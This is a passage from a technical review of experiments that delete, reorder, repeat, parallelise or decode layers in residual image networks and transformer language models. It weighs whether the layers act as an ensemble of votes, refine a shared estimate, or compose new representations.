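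Counting each layer as one vote is more reasonable. Suppose that the 54 votes are equal, that their errors are independent and normally distributed, that rescaling restores the average score after a deletion, and that noise in the votes causes the whole 6.1% error. Ten deletions would then raise the error to about 8%, and twenty to about 11%. The measured damage is clearly greater. Ideal refinement also predicts too little damage. If each layer closed a quarter of the remaining gap, the gap left after ten deletions would still be only about three millionths of the original distance. The trained network's layers seem to depend on each other in ways that neither idealized model includes.

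The survival formula also assumes that a path is unharmed if its own modules are present. But those modules receive a state that lacks other layers' updates, which is the objection Greff and colleagues raised to counting paths.

Greff and colleagues attribute the shuffling result to layers refining the same features, which should make them roughly interchangeable. They also point out that layers were shuffled only within groups of the same size, because the shapes have to match. In their account, the level of the features changes only between groups, so no shuffle moved high-level transformations ahead of low-level ones, although Veit and colleagues describe shuffling that way.

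### Why the first layers matter more

Every layer lies on exactly half of the paths, so the path count doesn't explain why deleting one layer would do more harm than deleting another. In Greff's account, deleting the first layer of a group should do more harm than deleting a later one, because the first layer supplies the initial estimate that the later layers refine.

Jastrzębski and colleagues deleted single layers from four image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the effect depended heavily on the layer's position. Two of the networks were standard designs, a 54-layer network like Veit's and a wide network with twelve layers. They built the other two for the study. One had ten layers, all at the same resolution and width. The other had thirty layers, with a simple averaging step after every ten to reduce the resolution.

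No single deletion had a drastic effect in the two standard networks. In the two purpose-built networks, deleting one of the first few layers was catastrophic, especially the first, while most later deletions had little effect. The size of the updates followed the same pattern. The first layer's update in the purpose-built networks was up to twice as large as the state it received, and later updates were much smaller relative to the state.

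Jastrzębski and colleagues attribute the difference to the convolutions outside the residual layers. The standard networks have three of these on the main route, one at the start and two where the size of the state changes, while the purpose-built networks have only the one at the start. The researchers suggest that a network needs a certain number of steps that build a new representation, and that the first residual layers perform these steps if no other part of the network does.

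These results are hard to explain by counting paths, because deleting a layer removes half of them in all four networks. A supporter of the ensemble reading could reply that the first layer has a much larger vote, but then the tolerance no longer comes from having many small votes, at least near the input. The pattern fits a network whose early layers compose, while the later ones could be either refining or voting.

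### Deleting and swapping transformer layers

Transformers show a similar pattern. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports what its authors believed to be the first replication of Veit's deletion experiment in a transformer. Only the first layer proved crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. The paper also cites Veit's original results as strong support for Greff's idea that neighbouring layers encode similar representations, so the same results have been used as evidence for both voting paths and iterative refinement.

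Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they compared deleting one with running the two in reverse order, and measured how much the predictions changed on a million tokens of varied text. They report that the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and that models with more layers were more robust.

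The first and last layers were again the exceptions. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the models' predictions, spreading probability over very many tokens rather than concentrating it on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions largely unchanged. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector. Without the first layer, the later layers get a kind of input that was absent from training.

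In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. This is good evidence against strict composition, in which each layer needs its predecessor's exact output. If layers worked that way, a swap should do more harm than a deletion, because it would break three connections (into the pair, inside it and out of it), while a deletion would break only the one between the layers on either side of the gap.

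Lad and colleagues infer from their layer swaps that some of the operations commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. This doesn't settle whether the layers are voting or refining, because fixed votes and identical refining steps both commute perfectly. Even layers that are neither fixed nor identical will nearly commute if their updates are small, because swapping them then changes each layer's input only slightly.

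GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, and Lad and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-2's designers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and probably encourages redundancy. Each of its layers also has fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less. Lad and colleagues could not separate these possible causes from other differences between the two model families.

From these and other measurements, they propose that language models work in four overlapping stages:

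- In *detokenization*, the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers concentrates on the few preceding tokens, and deletions do great damage.
- In *feature engineering*, the model builds up information about the context step by step, with little progress towards the next token.
- In *prediction ensembling*, from about the middle onwards, many components together turn these features into candidate predictions. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common here, and are most numerous about 85% of the way through.
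- In *residual sharpening*, the last layers remove features that are no longer useful. Neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber the ones that raise it.

In this scheme, Lad and colleagues describe the second stage as iterative refinement and compare the third to a vote among subnetworks. Their argument for voting is partly circular, since they hypothesise an ensemble because the layers tolerate deletion, which is what the ensemble is meant to explain. They also cite self-repair, in which later components offset part of the damage from a lesion, as evidence of parallel paths. But self-repair involves a change in later updates, which refinement predicts and which could not happen if the votes were fixed.

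They did test ensembling more directly in one case, by training simple classifiers to predict from a model's neurons whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that used several neurons beat those that used only one, and some were more accurate than the model itself. This supports the idea that individual neurons pool partial evidence. It is only weak evidence about layers, however, because a trained classifier can combine useful signals whether or not the layers that produced them depend on each other.

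### Pruning blocks of deep layers

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of consecutive layers from language models with 32 to 80 layers. They point out that the updates summed in the final state are not independent, so the mismatch a deletion creates in the next layer's input should generally be very damaging.

Their explanation of the tolerance is that the state changes slowly from layer to layer. If a block's output is nearly the same as its input, the next layer will hardly notice that the block is missing. To find such blocks, they measured the angle between the state before layer $\ell$ and the state $n$ layers later:

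$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_{\ell-1}\cdot h_{\ell+n-1}}{\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n-1}\rVert}\right)$$

The distance is 0 if the two states point in the same direction and ½ if they are perpendicular. For each block size $n$, the researchers removed the block with the smallest distance. These blocks were usually deep in the network, but blocks that included the final layer had some of the largest distances.

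Most of their main results come from models that they briefly retrained after pruning, a step they call healing, so these are not strictly lesion experiments. However, healing improved the question-answering scores only modestly. As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed almost flat until a threshold and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. This threshold was 45–55% of the layers for the Llama-2 models, 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and around 20% for the Qwen models.

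In the healed models, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily, even at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. The same pruned network can therefore seem to decline smoothly by one measure and abruptly by another, which is another reason not to treat a smooth curve as a sign that a network is an ensemble.

Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers, except the last, without measuring any angles. Without healing, this did much more damage than removing the block with the smallest distance, so how much a block changes the state helps predict the damage from removing it. Fixed votes would produce the same pattern. In the toy network whose layers each halve the gap, the size of an update is unrelated to the damage, because later layers make up most of the difference. The deep layers of these models do not seem to correct for missing layers that completely. But the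 result is equally compatible with small refinements that later layers only partly replace, or with a last layer that needs a particular kind of input.

### Reasoning suffers more than recall

Average loss and multiple-choice tests may overstate how well models tolerate missing layers. As soon as Gromov and colleagues began removing layers from Llama-2-70B, its scores fell on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. A small early error can spoil the rest of a chain of reasoning, so they checked whether long answers explained the drop on GSM8K. When the model wrote out its reasoning on MMLU, its score stayed flat under pruning, as it did without the written reasoning. They took this as initial evidence that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

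Later studies have mostly confirmed that reasoning is more fragile. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) compares deletions in LLaMA-3.1-8B on HellaSwag and on MathQA, a multiple-choice math test. MathQA accuracy was sensitive to deletions across more of the network than HellaSwag accuracy was. Removing early layers lowered MathQA accuracy by up to 6 percentage points, and losses continued into the middle layers. These losses are moderate, but the model only had to choose between given answers.

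Removing layers does far more damage when a model has to write long solutions. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) pruned Qwen3-8B by removing the layers that changed the state least. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its accuracy on AIME24 was close to zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. AIME24 consists of thirty competition problems whose solutions can run to thousands of tokens.

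The paper's accounts of deleting a single layer don't quite agree. The introduction says that AIME24 performance collapses, while the detailed results say that Qwen3-8B still largely benefited from more thinking time with one layer missing and lost this benefit with two or three missing. Deleting one layer substantially impaired a second model, s1.1-7B. It often fell into loops, in one case repeating "17 divides 83521-17" until the answer was useless. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 worked solutions did not restore either model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning.

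Some of this fragility can be explained by errors accumulating over many steps. If a lesion raises the chance of a fatal error from 0.1% to 1% per step, the chance of completing ten steps falls only from 99% to 90%, but the chance of completing 200 steps falls from 82% to 13%. Voting and refinement could both produce a small loss of reliability at each step that becomes noticeable only on long tasks.

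Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, show that compounding can't be the whole explanation. They deleted single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters. News summaries mostly stayed good, but deleting certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and a programming test. Those layers differed between models and tasks, and deleting other layers had little effect.

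Shrestha and colleagues then gave Llama 200 short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and looked only at the first token of the answer. Deleting layers near the middle of the network still lowered accuracy substantially, even though errors couldn't build up over a chain of steps. In Qwen, deleting layer 23 led to many more unbalanced parentheses in the model's code. They conclude that pruning can damage specific skills directly. The models still wrote fluent text near several of the sharp drops, so general incoherence doesn't explain the failures either.

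Retraining restored only part of the lost performance. In their most favourable test, Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned pruned models on the intact models' solutions to GSM8K training problems. Llama recovered from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. They also tested a smaller Llama model whose developers had removed half of its layers and then retrained it on about 94 billion tokens. Even after further fine-tuning, it kept only about half of the baseline score on GSM8K. They treat this case as suggestive and don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

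The arithmetic result doesn't fit either explanation of the tolerance well. If many layers voted on the answer to a sum, losing one should not matter much. If each layer only improved an already usable answer, losing one in the middle should make the answer slightly less precise. A sharp drop at a few layers looks more like composition, in which one layer computes something that later layers need and can't easily replace. Averages over ordinary text can hide this kind of dependence, because most tokens don't require arithmetic.

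### Which results bear on voting and refinement

Most of the deletion and reordering results are evidence only against the idea that every layer builds a new level of representation. Deleting one layer has a mild effect, deleting several raises the error gradually, and the network tolerates swapped and shuffled layers, but none of this distinguishes voting from refinement. The short gradient paths don't distinguish them either, since a purely refining network can produce them.

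The uneven results are more useful. Deleting the first layers does the most damage, and performance drops severely after twenty deletions. Both findings count against a large collection of equal and independent votes, but they don't establish refinement, because early layers that compose new representations would produce the same pattern. Removing a block also does more harm when that block changes the state more, which counts against refinement in which later layers replace nearly everything that is missing. A weaker form of refinement would fit all of these findings, as would voting among the middle layers with some composition at the ends. Telling those two apart requires measuring how the remaining layers' updates change after a deletion, as well as how much worse the final prediction becomes.

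## Experiments that repeat, share or run layers in parallel

Repeating a layer, or running several layers on the same input, distinguishes the toy voting and refining networks better than deleting layers does. Repeating a layer helps only the refining network. Running many layers in parallel can make the refining network overshoot but has no effect on the voting network.

Both tests are sensitive to scale. Repeating a layer adds an extra update, which can push the state outside the range that later layers received in training. Running layers in parallel produces several updates, and the result depends on whether researchers add or average them.

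### Repeating the last layer of an image network

Jastrzębski and colleagues took their trained 54-layer network, ResNet-110, and applied its last layer 20 extra times. The state's values exploded, so the researchers scaled the layer's update to keep the state near its usual range. With this correction, the loss on the training images, averaged over four runs, fell from 0.0012 to 0.001. The loss on the test images rose, although accuracy improved slightly.

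The improvement came from borderline images, where shifting the probability by less than 10% would change whether the prediction was correct. The test set of 10,000 images contained about 51 of these, and accuracy on them rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of about five images.

The drop in training loss is weak evidence for refinement. The network was already confident about every training image before the extra steps. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct category's score grows, so counting a fixed vote for that category several times would also lower the loss. On test images that the network confidently gets wrong, the repeated votes go to the wrong category and raise the loss. Even in the unmodified network, the last layer lowered the training loss and raised the test loss.

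The borderline images are somewhat better evidence for iterative refinement, because extra confidence alone doesn't change which category comes first. But counting a mostly correct vote several times could also change the top category in a few close cases. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the rescaled updates kept pointing against the loss gradient through all the extra steps, but a fixed vote could do the same. The experiment shows that this layer can run many more times without ruining the prediction, as long as its steps are small.

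### Rearranging the middle of a language model

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, compared several changes to the same trained language models. The title likens layers to a line of painters who pass along a canvas, each of whom may add a few strokes. They worked mainly with the 32-layer Llama-2-7B and the 24-layer BERT-Large. They left the first and last layers alone and changed a progressively larger block of middle layers. For Llama-2, they took the median score over five benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model's performance.

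The table lists the changes from the most damaging to the least, next to what the two simplest toy networks would predict.

| Change to the middle layers | If each layer casts a fixed vote | If every layer makes the same refinement step |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the centre layer replace them all | Harm, because one vote counts many times | No change |
| The network skips them | Gradual loss | Gradual loss |
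| All run on the same input, and the next layer gets the average | Harm, because averaging shrinks the votes | Harm, because many steps become one |
| They run in reverse order | No change | No change |
| They run in random order | No change | No change |
| All run on the same input and average their results, three times in a row | Less harm than one averaged run | Less harm than one averaged run |

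Neither prediction fits the whole ranking. Reversing or shuffling the layers did less harm than skipping them, so a layer can still contribute when it runs out of order. But both changes did some harm, and did more as the block grew, which neither fixed votes nor identical steps would explain. Reversing the layers did more harm than shuffling them. Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because a random order leaves some pairs of layers in their original sequence.

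The averaged runs test voting less directly than they seem to. Averaging the states that ten layers produce keeps the incoming state whole but divides every update by ten. If the updates were fixed votes, they would lose nine-tenths of their weight, and ten averaged runs in a row would restore it. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of runs grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, except when nearly the whole network ran in parallel. Refinement in small steps predicts much the same result, because applying the average of ten corrections ten times has about the same effect as applying each correction once.

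Sun and colleagues tried several runs for a different reason. Some layers might contribute only after others have supplied a suitable input, just as a painter who adds wheels needs to see a car first. Those layers could then contribute on a second run. The improvement also fits this idea, which is closer to composition than to voting or refinement.

The damage also depended on the task. Under most of the changes, scores fell fastest on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and ARC, a set of science exam questions. Scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense, fell more slowly. In one GSM8K answer, Llama-2-7B with a few middle layers in parallel set up every calculation correctly but worked out 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. Shrestha and colleagues found similar damage to short sums after deleting single layers.

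Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B, while Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. The main BERT results are harder to interpret because the standard evaluation includes fine-tuning, which lets the model adapt to its new arrangement.

### Adding up updates from parallel layers

For a cleaner test of voting, the parallel layers' updates have to be added at full size. Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, did this with Llama-2-7B. For two neighbouring layers, they replaced the normal calculation with

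$$h_{\ell+1} \approx h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + f_{\ell+1}(h_{\ell-1})$$

so the second layer no longer receives the first one's update. If the layers cast fixed votes, the two sides are exactly equal.

The intact model had a perplexity of 6.2 on Calvo González and colleagues' sample of text. Running ten consecutive layers from the second half of the network in parallel raised it to 9.3, and shuffling a similar block raised it to 9.1. They emphasise how small these increases are, and infer that many layers work at the same level of abstraction. The increases are small compared with what one would expect from strict composition. But the rise from 6.2 to 9.3 adds about 0.4 to the loss, so these layers do use each other's updates.

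Running layers in pairs let the change cover much more of the network. With 26 of the 32 layers in 13 pairs, perplexity rose to only 9.1. Triplets worked less well. Refinement in small steps predicts this pattern, because a layer in a pair misses at most one earlier correction, while the last of ten parallel layers misses nine. Votes that depend weakly on each other predict it too, so the success of pairs doesn't favour either reading. The damage from the larger group is evidence against fully independent votes, but perplexity doesn't measure whether the state overshot its target, as refinement with large steps would predict.

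Calvo González and colleagues then built a faster version for practical use. It adds the attention outputs of both layers in a pair before either layer's feed-forward network runs, so the two layers still exchange some information. With seven pairs, Llama-2-7B scored 45.3% on MMLU, compared with 45.8% for the intact model. An eighth pair lowered the score to 40.8% and a ninth to 35.2%. Over the same range, accuracy on PiQA, a test of physical common sense, stayed close to 78%.

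The smaller Llama-3.2-3B dropped from 54.8% to 46.9% on MMLU when the researchers ran a sixth pair of layers in parallel. Fine-tuning only the parallel layers brought it back to about 53%, short of the original 56.1%. The layers can therefore learn to work with less information from their neighbours, but in the original model they were using some of the information that running them in parallel removes.

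### Why repetition can do more harm than deletion

Of the changes Sun and colleagues tested, replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre one hurt performance most. Performance quickly fell to chance as more layers were replaced. If the middle layers all performed the same refinement step, the replacement would have made no difference. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a way of representing information but perform different functions.

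More surprisingly, the copies did more damage than leaving the layers out. Sun and colleagues compared the states inside Llama-2-7B after each change to a small block of middle layers. When the network skipped the layers, the similarities between states followed the same pattern as in the intact model. With the copies, the states drifted apart, and their variance grew sharply in the last two layers. The centre layer evidently kept adding to the state after it had done its work.

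Voting can produce this result. In the earlier example of a ten-layer voting network, removing five layers and rescaling raises the typical error from 0.095 to 0.134. Replacing those five layers with five runs of one of them raises the error to 0.164, because that layer's noise counts five times.

Refinement can produce it too, if different layers make different corrections. Suppose a state contains two numbers, each at distance 1 from its target, and the network has four layers in the order A, B, A, B. Layer A halves the first distance but adds 0.2 to the second. Layer B reduces the second distance by three-quarters. Every layer of the intact network lowers the total squared error, so this is refinement in the sense of Jastrzębski's derivation.

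| | First gap | Second gap | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Intact network (A, B, A, B) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Both B layers deleted | 0.25 | 1.4 | 2.02 |
| Both B layers replaced by A | 0.06 | 1.8 | 3.24 |

The copies of A keep improving the first number, but their side effects on the second build up because no B layer removes them. So a network's failure when one layer is repeated is evidence against a single refinement step that works anywhere in the network, but not against refinement by specialised layers that each rely on the others to make the remaining corrections.

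### Repeating blocks in newer models

If refinement takes several different layers, the natural unit to repeat is a block containing all of them. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, the hobbyist David Noel Ng, posting as dnhkng (2026), reports that running seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B twice, without retraining, improved its scores on every benchmark of a public leaderboard. Ng says that repeating a single layer did nothing and repeating too many made the model worse. But another hobbyist's blog post, Austin's Nerdy Things' *One Layer, +12%*, reports a gain from one layer in a small model, according to its title. Both reports are informal.

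*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tests the refinement idea more systematically by repeating layers in models that were not trained to loop. It reapplies a chosen range of layers while keeping the state close to where the normal pass would have taken it. The paper reports "modest but consistent" gains in accuracy across several benchmarks. This constraint on the state resembles the scaling factor that Jastrzębski and colleagues needed for their image network.

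In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tried repeating and removing every possible block of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and measured accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy the most. Accuracy collapsed when they repeated or removed a block that crossed a boundary around layer 6. This fits the idea that early layers build a representation that the middle layers then work on. However, the best of several hundred blocks will look good partly by luck, and the test covered only one model and one benchmark.

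*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) reports much larger gains on maths problems from skipping some layers and repeating others, with a different combination for each problem. It also finds that more problems become solvable as the search allows more repetition. This is almost guaranteed, because raising the limit on repetition adds new combinations and keeps all the old ones.

Westerhoff and colleagues repeated this study on six models and confirmed that repeating layers solved more problems than skipping them. But the search checks each combination against the known answer and counts a problem as solved if any combination gets it right. At the easiest level, Qwen3-8B answered about 48% of the problems normally, while the search found a working combination for 88.5%. When the researchers chose one combination in advance and applied it to every problem at that level, accuracy stayed at about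 48%.

The pattern was similar in four of the other models. Only Qwen3-32B clearly gained from a fixed combination, and Westerhoff and colleagues attribute this to the model giving its answer before a 50-token cut-off, not to better reasoning. They also tried to train a small network to choose a good combination for each problem, but in their own setup it always ranked the normal order first.

Wrong answers that were already close to the correct one were about 1.5 times as likely to be fixable by some combination of edits as wrong answers unrelated to it. Westerhoff and colleagues therefore suspected that the successful combinations make small adjustments instead of adding new reasoning. This could be refinement, but small random changes would also correct near misses more often than other errors. When a successful combination had several edits, undoing one of them broke the fix 45–67% of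 the time, depending on the model. If extra passes generally improved the estimate, removing one should usually do less damage than that.

### Networks trained to reuse layers

The results so far come from networks that were not trained to reuse layers. Jastrzębski and colleagues built reuse into the training of ResNet-110, which has three groups of 18 layers. In each group, they kept the first few layers separate and made all the later ones share one set of weights. This cut the number of parameters by about two-thirds.

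The simple version fitted the training images about as well as ResNet-38, an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters, but did worse on new images. Applying the same operation repeatedly also made the values in the state explode at the start of training. The researchers fixed this mainly by giving each use of the shared layer its own batch-normalisation statistics. They also gave each use its own learned scale and offset, with the scale starting at a low value.

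| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38, ordinary | about 570,000 | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| ResNet-110, shared layers | about 570,000 | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| ResNet-110, ordinary | about 1,740,000 | 6.13% | 27.54% |

On CIFAR-10, the shared network closed less than half the gap between the two ordinary networks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten, it was slightly worse than ResNet-38. Lengthening the shared network to 182 convolutions raised its CIFAR-10 error to 6.97%. So one set of weights can be reused for many steps, but separate layers learn something that the repeated copies don't replace. Even the successful version doesn't repeat exactly the same function, because each use normalises its input differently.

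*Is One Layer Enough?* reports a more complete success with models that make predictions from tables. It compares three small models trained on synthetic tables. The first had six separate layers, the second had one layer, and the third ran a single layer six times during both training and use. The looped model performed almost identically to the six-layer model on real datasets, with 750,154 parameters instead of 3,717,514. The one-layer model without looping was clearly worse. Looping did not save computation, since training took 69 hours, compared with 62 for the six-layer model.

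The paper takes this as support for the view that depth in these models mainly allows repeated computation. The hypothesis is reasonable, but equal accuracy doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. The looped model had to learn a single step that works six times in a row, while the six-layer model could have reached the same accuracy with six specialised layers. The models were also small and performed worse than the best tabular models.

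Language models can also learn to loop. Huginn, the recurrent-depth model by Geiping and colleagues, reuses a group of its central layers, which according to *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* improves its reasoning without adding parameters. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) introduces looping late in training by adapting a block of four layers. Among six candidate blocks, those in the middle of the network usually worked best. Westerhoff and colleagues also found that the most useful block to repeat in an unmodified model was in this region. Middle layers may be easier to turn into a refinement step, but these results don't show that they acted as one before being adapted.

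For ordinary tabular models, the direct evidence is more mixed than the looped model's success suggests. *Is One Layer Enough?* tested six existing models and found that repeating certain single layers slightly improved some of them, including LimiX-16M and the first version of TabPFN. Most of the models also tolerated the loss of a middle or late layer. But they were considerably more sensitive than language models to swapping layers, which suggests that neighbouring layers don't all perform the same step.

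## Predictions read from the intermediate layers

Deleting, repeating or rearranging layers can push a network into states that never occurred in training. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the network intact and converting the state after each layer into a prediction. In a language model, this gives one probability distribution over the vocabulary per layer, and researchers call the sequence of distributions a prediction trajectory.

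In many models, the predictions read from successive layers approach the final prediction step by step, as they should if the layers refine a shared estimate. This convergence alone is weak evidence for refinement, because a running count of votes also approaches the final count. Predictions that change direction between layers, or that reach the right answer and then move away from it, are more informative.

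### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the simplest method, the logit lens, in 2020. (A logit is the score a model gives a token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.) Starting from the state after layer $\ell$, the rest of the model computes

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} f_k(h_{k-1})\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the readout's linear map. The logit lens leaves out the sum:

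$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

Reading a prediction from the state after layer $\ell$ is equivalent to removing every later layer at once. The prediction is sensible only if that state is already in a form the readout can use.

In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the decoded predictions approached the final one fairly steadily. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Nora Belrose and colleagues report less success with other models. On their example text, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read. Keeping the model's final layer in the calculation, which nostalgebraist later proposed, helped only partly.

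Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens is biased. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, they averaged the probability that the lens assigned to it over many texts, and compared this average, $q_\ell(v)$, with the average in the model's final output, $p(v)$. An unbiased lens would give the same average for every token, even if it were often wrong about particular texts. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

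$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives a token on average about one-sixteenth of the probability the model gives it (a geometric mean, weighted by how often the model predicts each token). For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

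With a bias this large, the logit lens's trajectory can't be a series of well-founded beliefs. A rational observer's beliefs don't move in a predictable direction, because the observer would already have taken any predictable change into account. But anyone who knew which tokens the lens underrates could predict that their probabilities would tend to rise in later layers.

The bias would also be a problem for the refinement reading, since Greff and colleagues require every layer's state to be an unbiased estimate. But their condition concerns the features inside the network. The bias may come from how the lens decodes the state, and Belrose and colleagues designed a correction on that assumption.

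### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects two problems with the logit lens. The first is that the logit lens replaces all later updates with zero. If these updates have a non-zero average, the model can learn to rely on that average as a constant, and removing it gives the readout a state unlike those it received in training. Belrose and colleagues therefore add a learned vector $b_\ell$ to stand in for the missing updates.

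The second problem is that different layers may encode the same information differently. In Pythia 12B, an early layer introduces two dimensions whose variance is so large that they dominate all comparisons between states. With those two removed, the covariances between dimensions drift gradually with depth, so states become less alike the more layers separate them. The covariances often change sharply at the final layer. A learned matrix $A_\ell$ translates from one layer's encoding to the encoding that the readout expects:

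$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The model itself stays fixed. For each layer, training chooses the matrix and the vector that make the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final output $p_{\text{final}}$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

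The correction is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the true next token, so training doesn't reward it for learning anything about the text that the model hasn't learned. The correction initially changes nothing, and training takes only 250 steps.

The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and a lower perplexity at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Perplexity fell with depth, so later states generally gave better predictions. A correction trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest increase in loss. The increase was larger between layers with less similar covariances (a rank correlation of −0.78).

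This easy transfer shows that neighbouring layers use nearly the same encoding, which is further evidence against the idea that every layer creates a new level of representation. It doesn't favour refinement over voting, though, because the network also needs votes to be in a common format to add them up.

A learned correction could find patterns in the state that the model does not use. Belrose and colleagues checked this by finding the directions in the state that most affected the lens's output, then erasing each of them inside the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little on the model. The tuned lens therefore seems to decode information that the model uses, at least at this layer.

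### A random walk converges too

Suppose that each layer adds an independent random number with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. No layer corrects anything and there is no target to approach. After $k$ of $n$ layers, the gap between the current state and the final one is the sum of the $n-k$ updates still to come, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_n - h_k) = (n-k)\,\sigma^2$$

The typical distance to the final state shrinks at every layer and reaches zero at the last, because the final state is wherever the walk stops. The table compares this walk with a refining network in which each layer closes a tenth of the remaining distance to a fixed target. Both have 32 layers, and the percentages give the typical distance from each network's own final state, relative to the distance at the start.

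| Layers completed | Random votes | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 87% | 41% |
| 16 | 71% | 16% |
| 24 | 50% | 5% |
| 31 | 18% | 0.4% |

The refining network converges sooner, but the shape of the curve isn't enough to tell which mechanism is at work. A voting network whose votes get smaller with depth could produce the right-hand column, and a refining network whose layers close different fractions of the gap could produce the middle one.

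The tuned lens would also work well on a voting network. If the votes had non-zero averages, training would set the vector $b_\ell$ to the sum of the average votes from the layers after $\ell$. The corrections for two neighbouring layers would then differ by only one average vote, so a correction trained for one layer would work on the other with little loss of accuracy.

The training objective makes convergence even less surprising. Each lens is trained to match the final output as closely as its layer's state allows. The next layer's state usually contains most of the same information plus one more update, so its lens can usually match the output at least as well.

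The fall in perplexity is somewhat stronger evidence for iterative refinement than convergence to the final output, because a random walk would never become good at predicting text. It shows that information about the next token becomes easier to decode in later layers. However, adding up votes that each contain a little evidence about the next token would have the same effect.

### Greff's measurement in an image network

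Greff and colleagues had already looked for convergence inside an image network, using the values of its features instead of decoded predictions. Their condition requires a feature's error relative to its target value $A$ to average to zero after every layer. They tested this in ResNet-50, which has 16 layers in the sense used here, on 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set. They computed the mean and standard deviation of each feature's error over the photographs, then averaged the results within each layer.

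The mean error was close to zero in the first three of the network's four groups of layers. The standard deviation fell from layer to layer in every group, which Greff and colleagues interpret as the refinement converging. In the fourth group, the layers seemed to underestimate the features. They call this a probable weak link in the architecture, but their condition could equally fail there.

They describe $A$ as unknown and don't state what they used in its place, which makes the falling spread hard to interpret. The obvious choice is the output of the group's last layer, but that would build convergence into the measurement. The error after the last layer would be zero by definition, and the random-walk argument would apply to the layers before it. In a group of six layers with independent updates of equal size, the standard deviation of the error after successive layers would be about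 2.2, 2, 1.7, 1.4, 1 and 0 times that of a single update.

The near-zero mean has a similar weakness, because averaging over all the values in a layer lets overestimates of some features cancel underestimates of others. A better test would need a target that doesn't come from the layers under study, which is hard to find for features that exist only inside this network.

### Do updates reduce the loss?

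For a network's predictions there is an outside target, the correct answer. Jastrzębski and colleagues used it to study the direction of the updates in their four image networks. They measured the cosine of the angle between each update and the gradient of the loss at the state the layer received:

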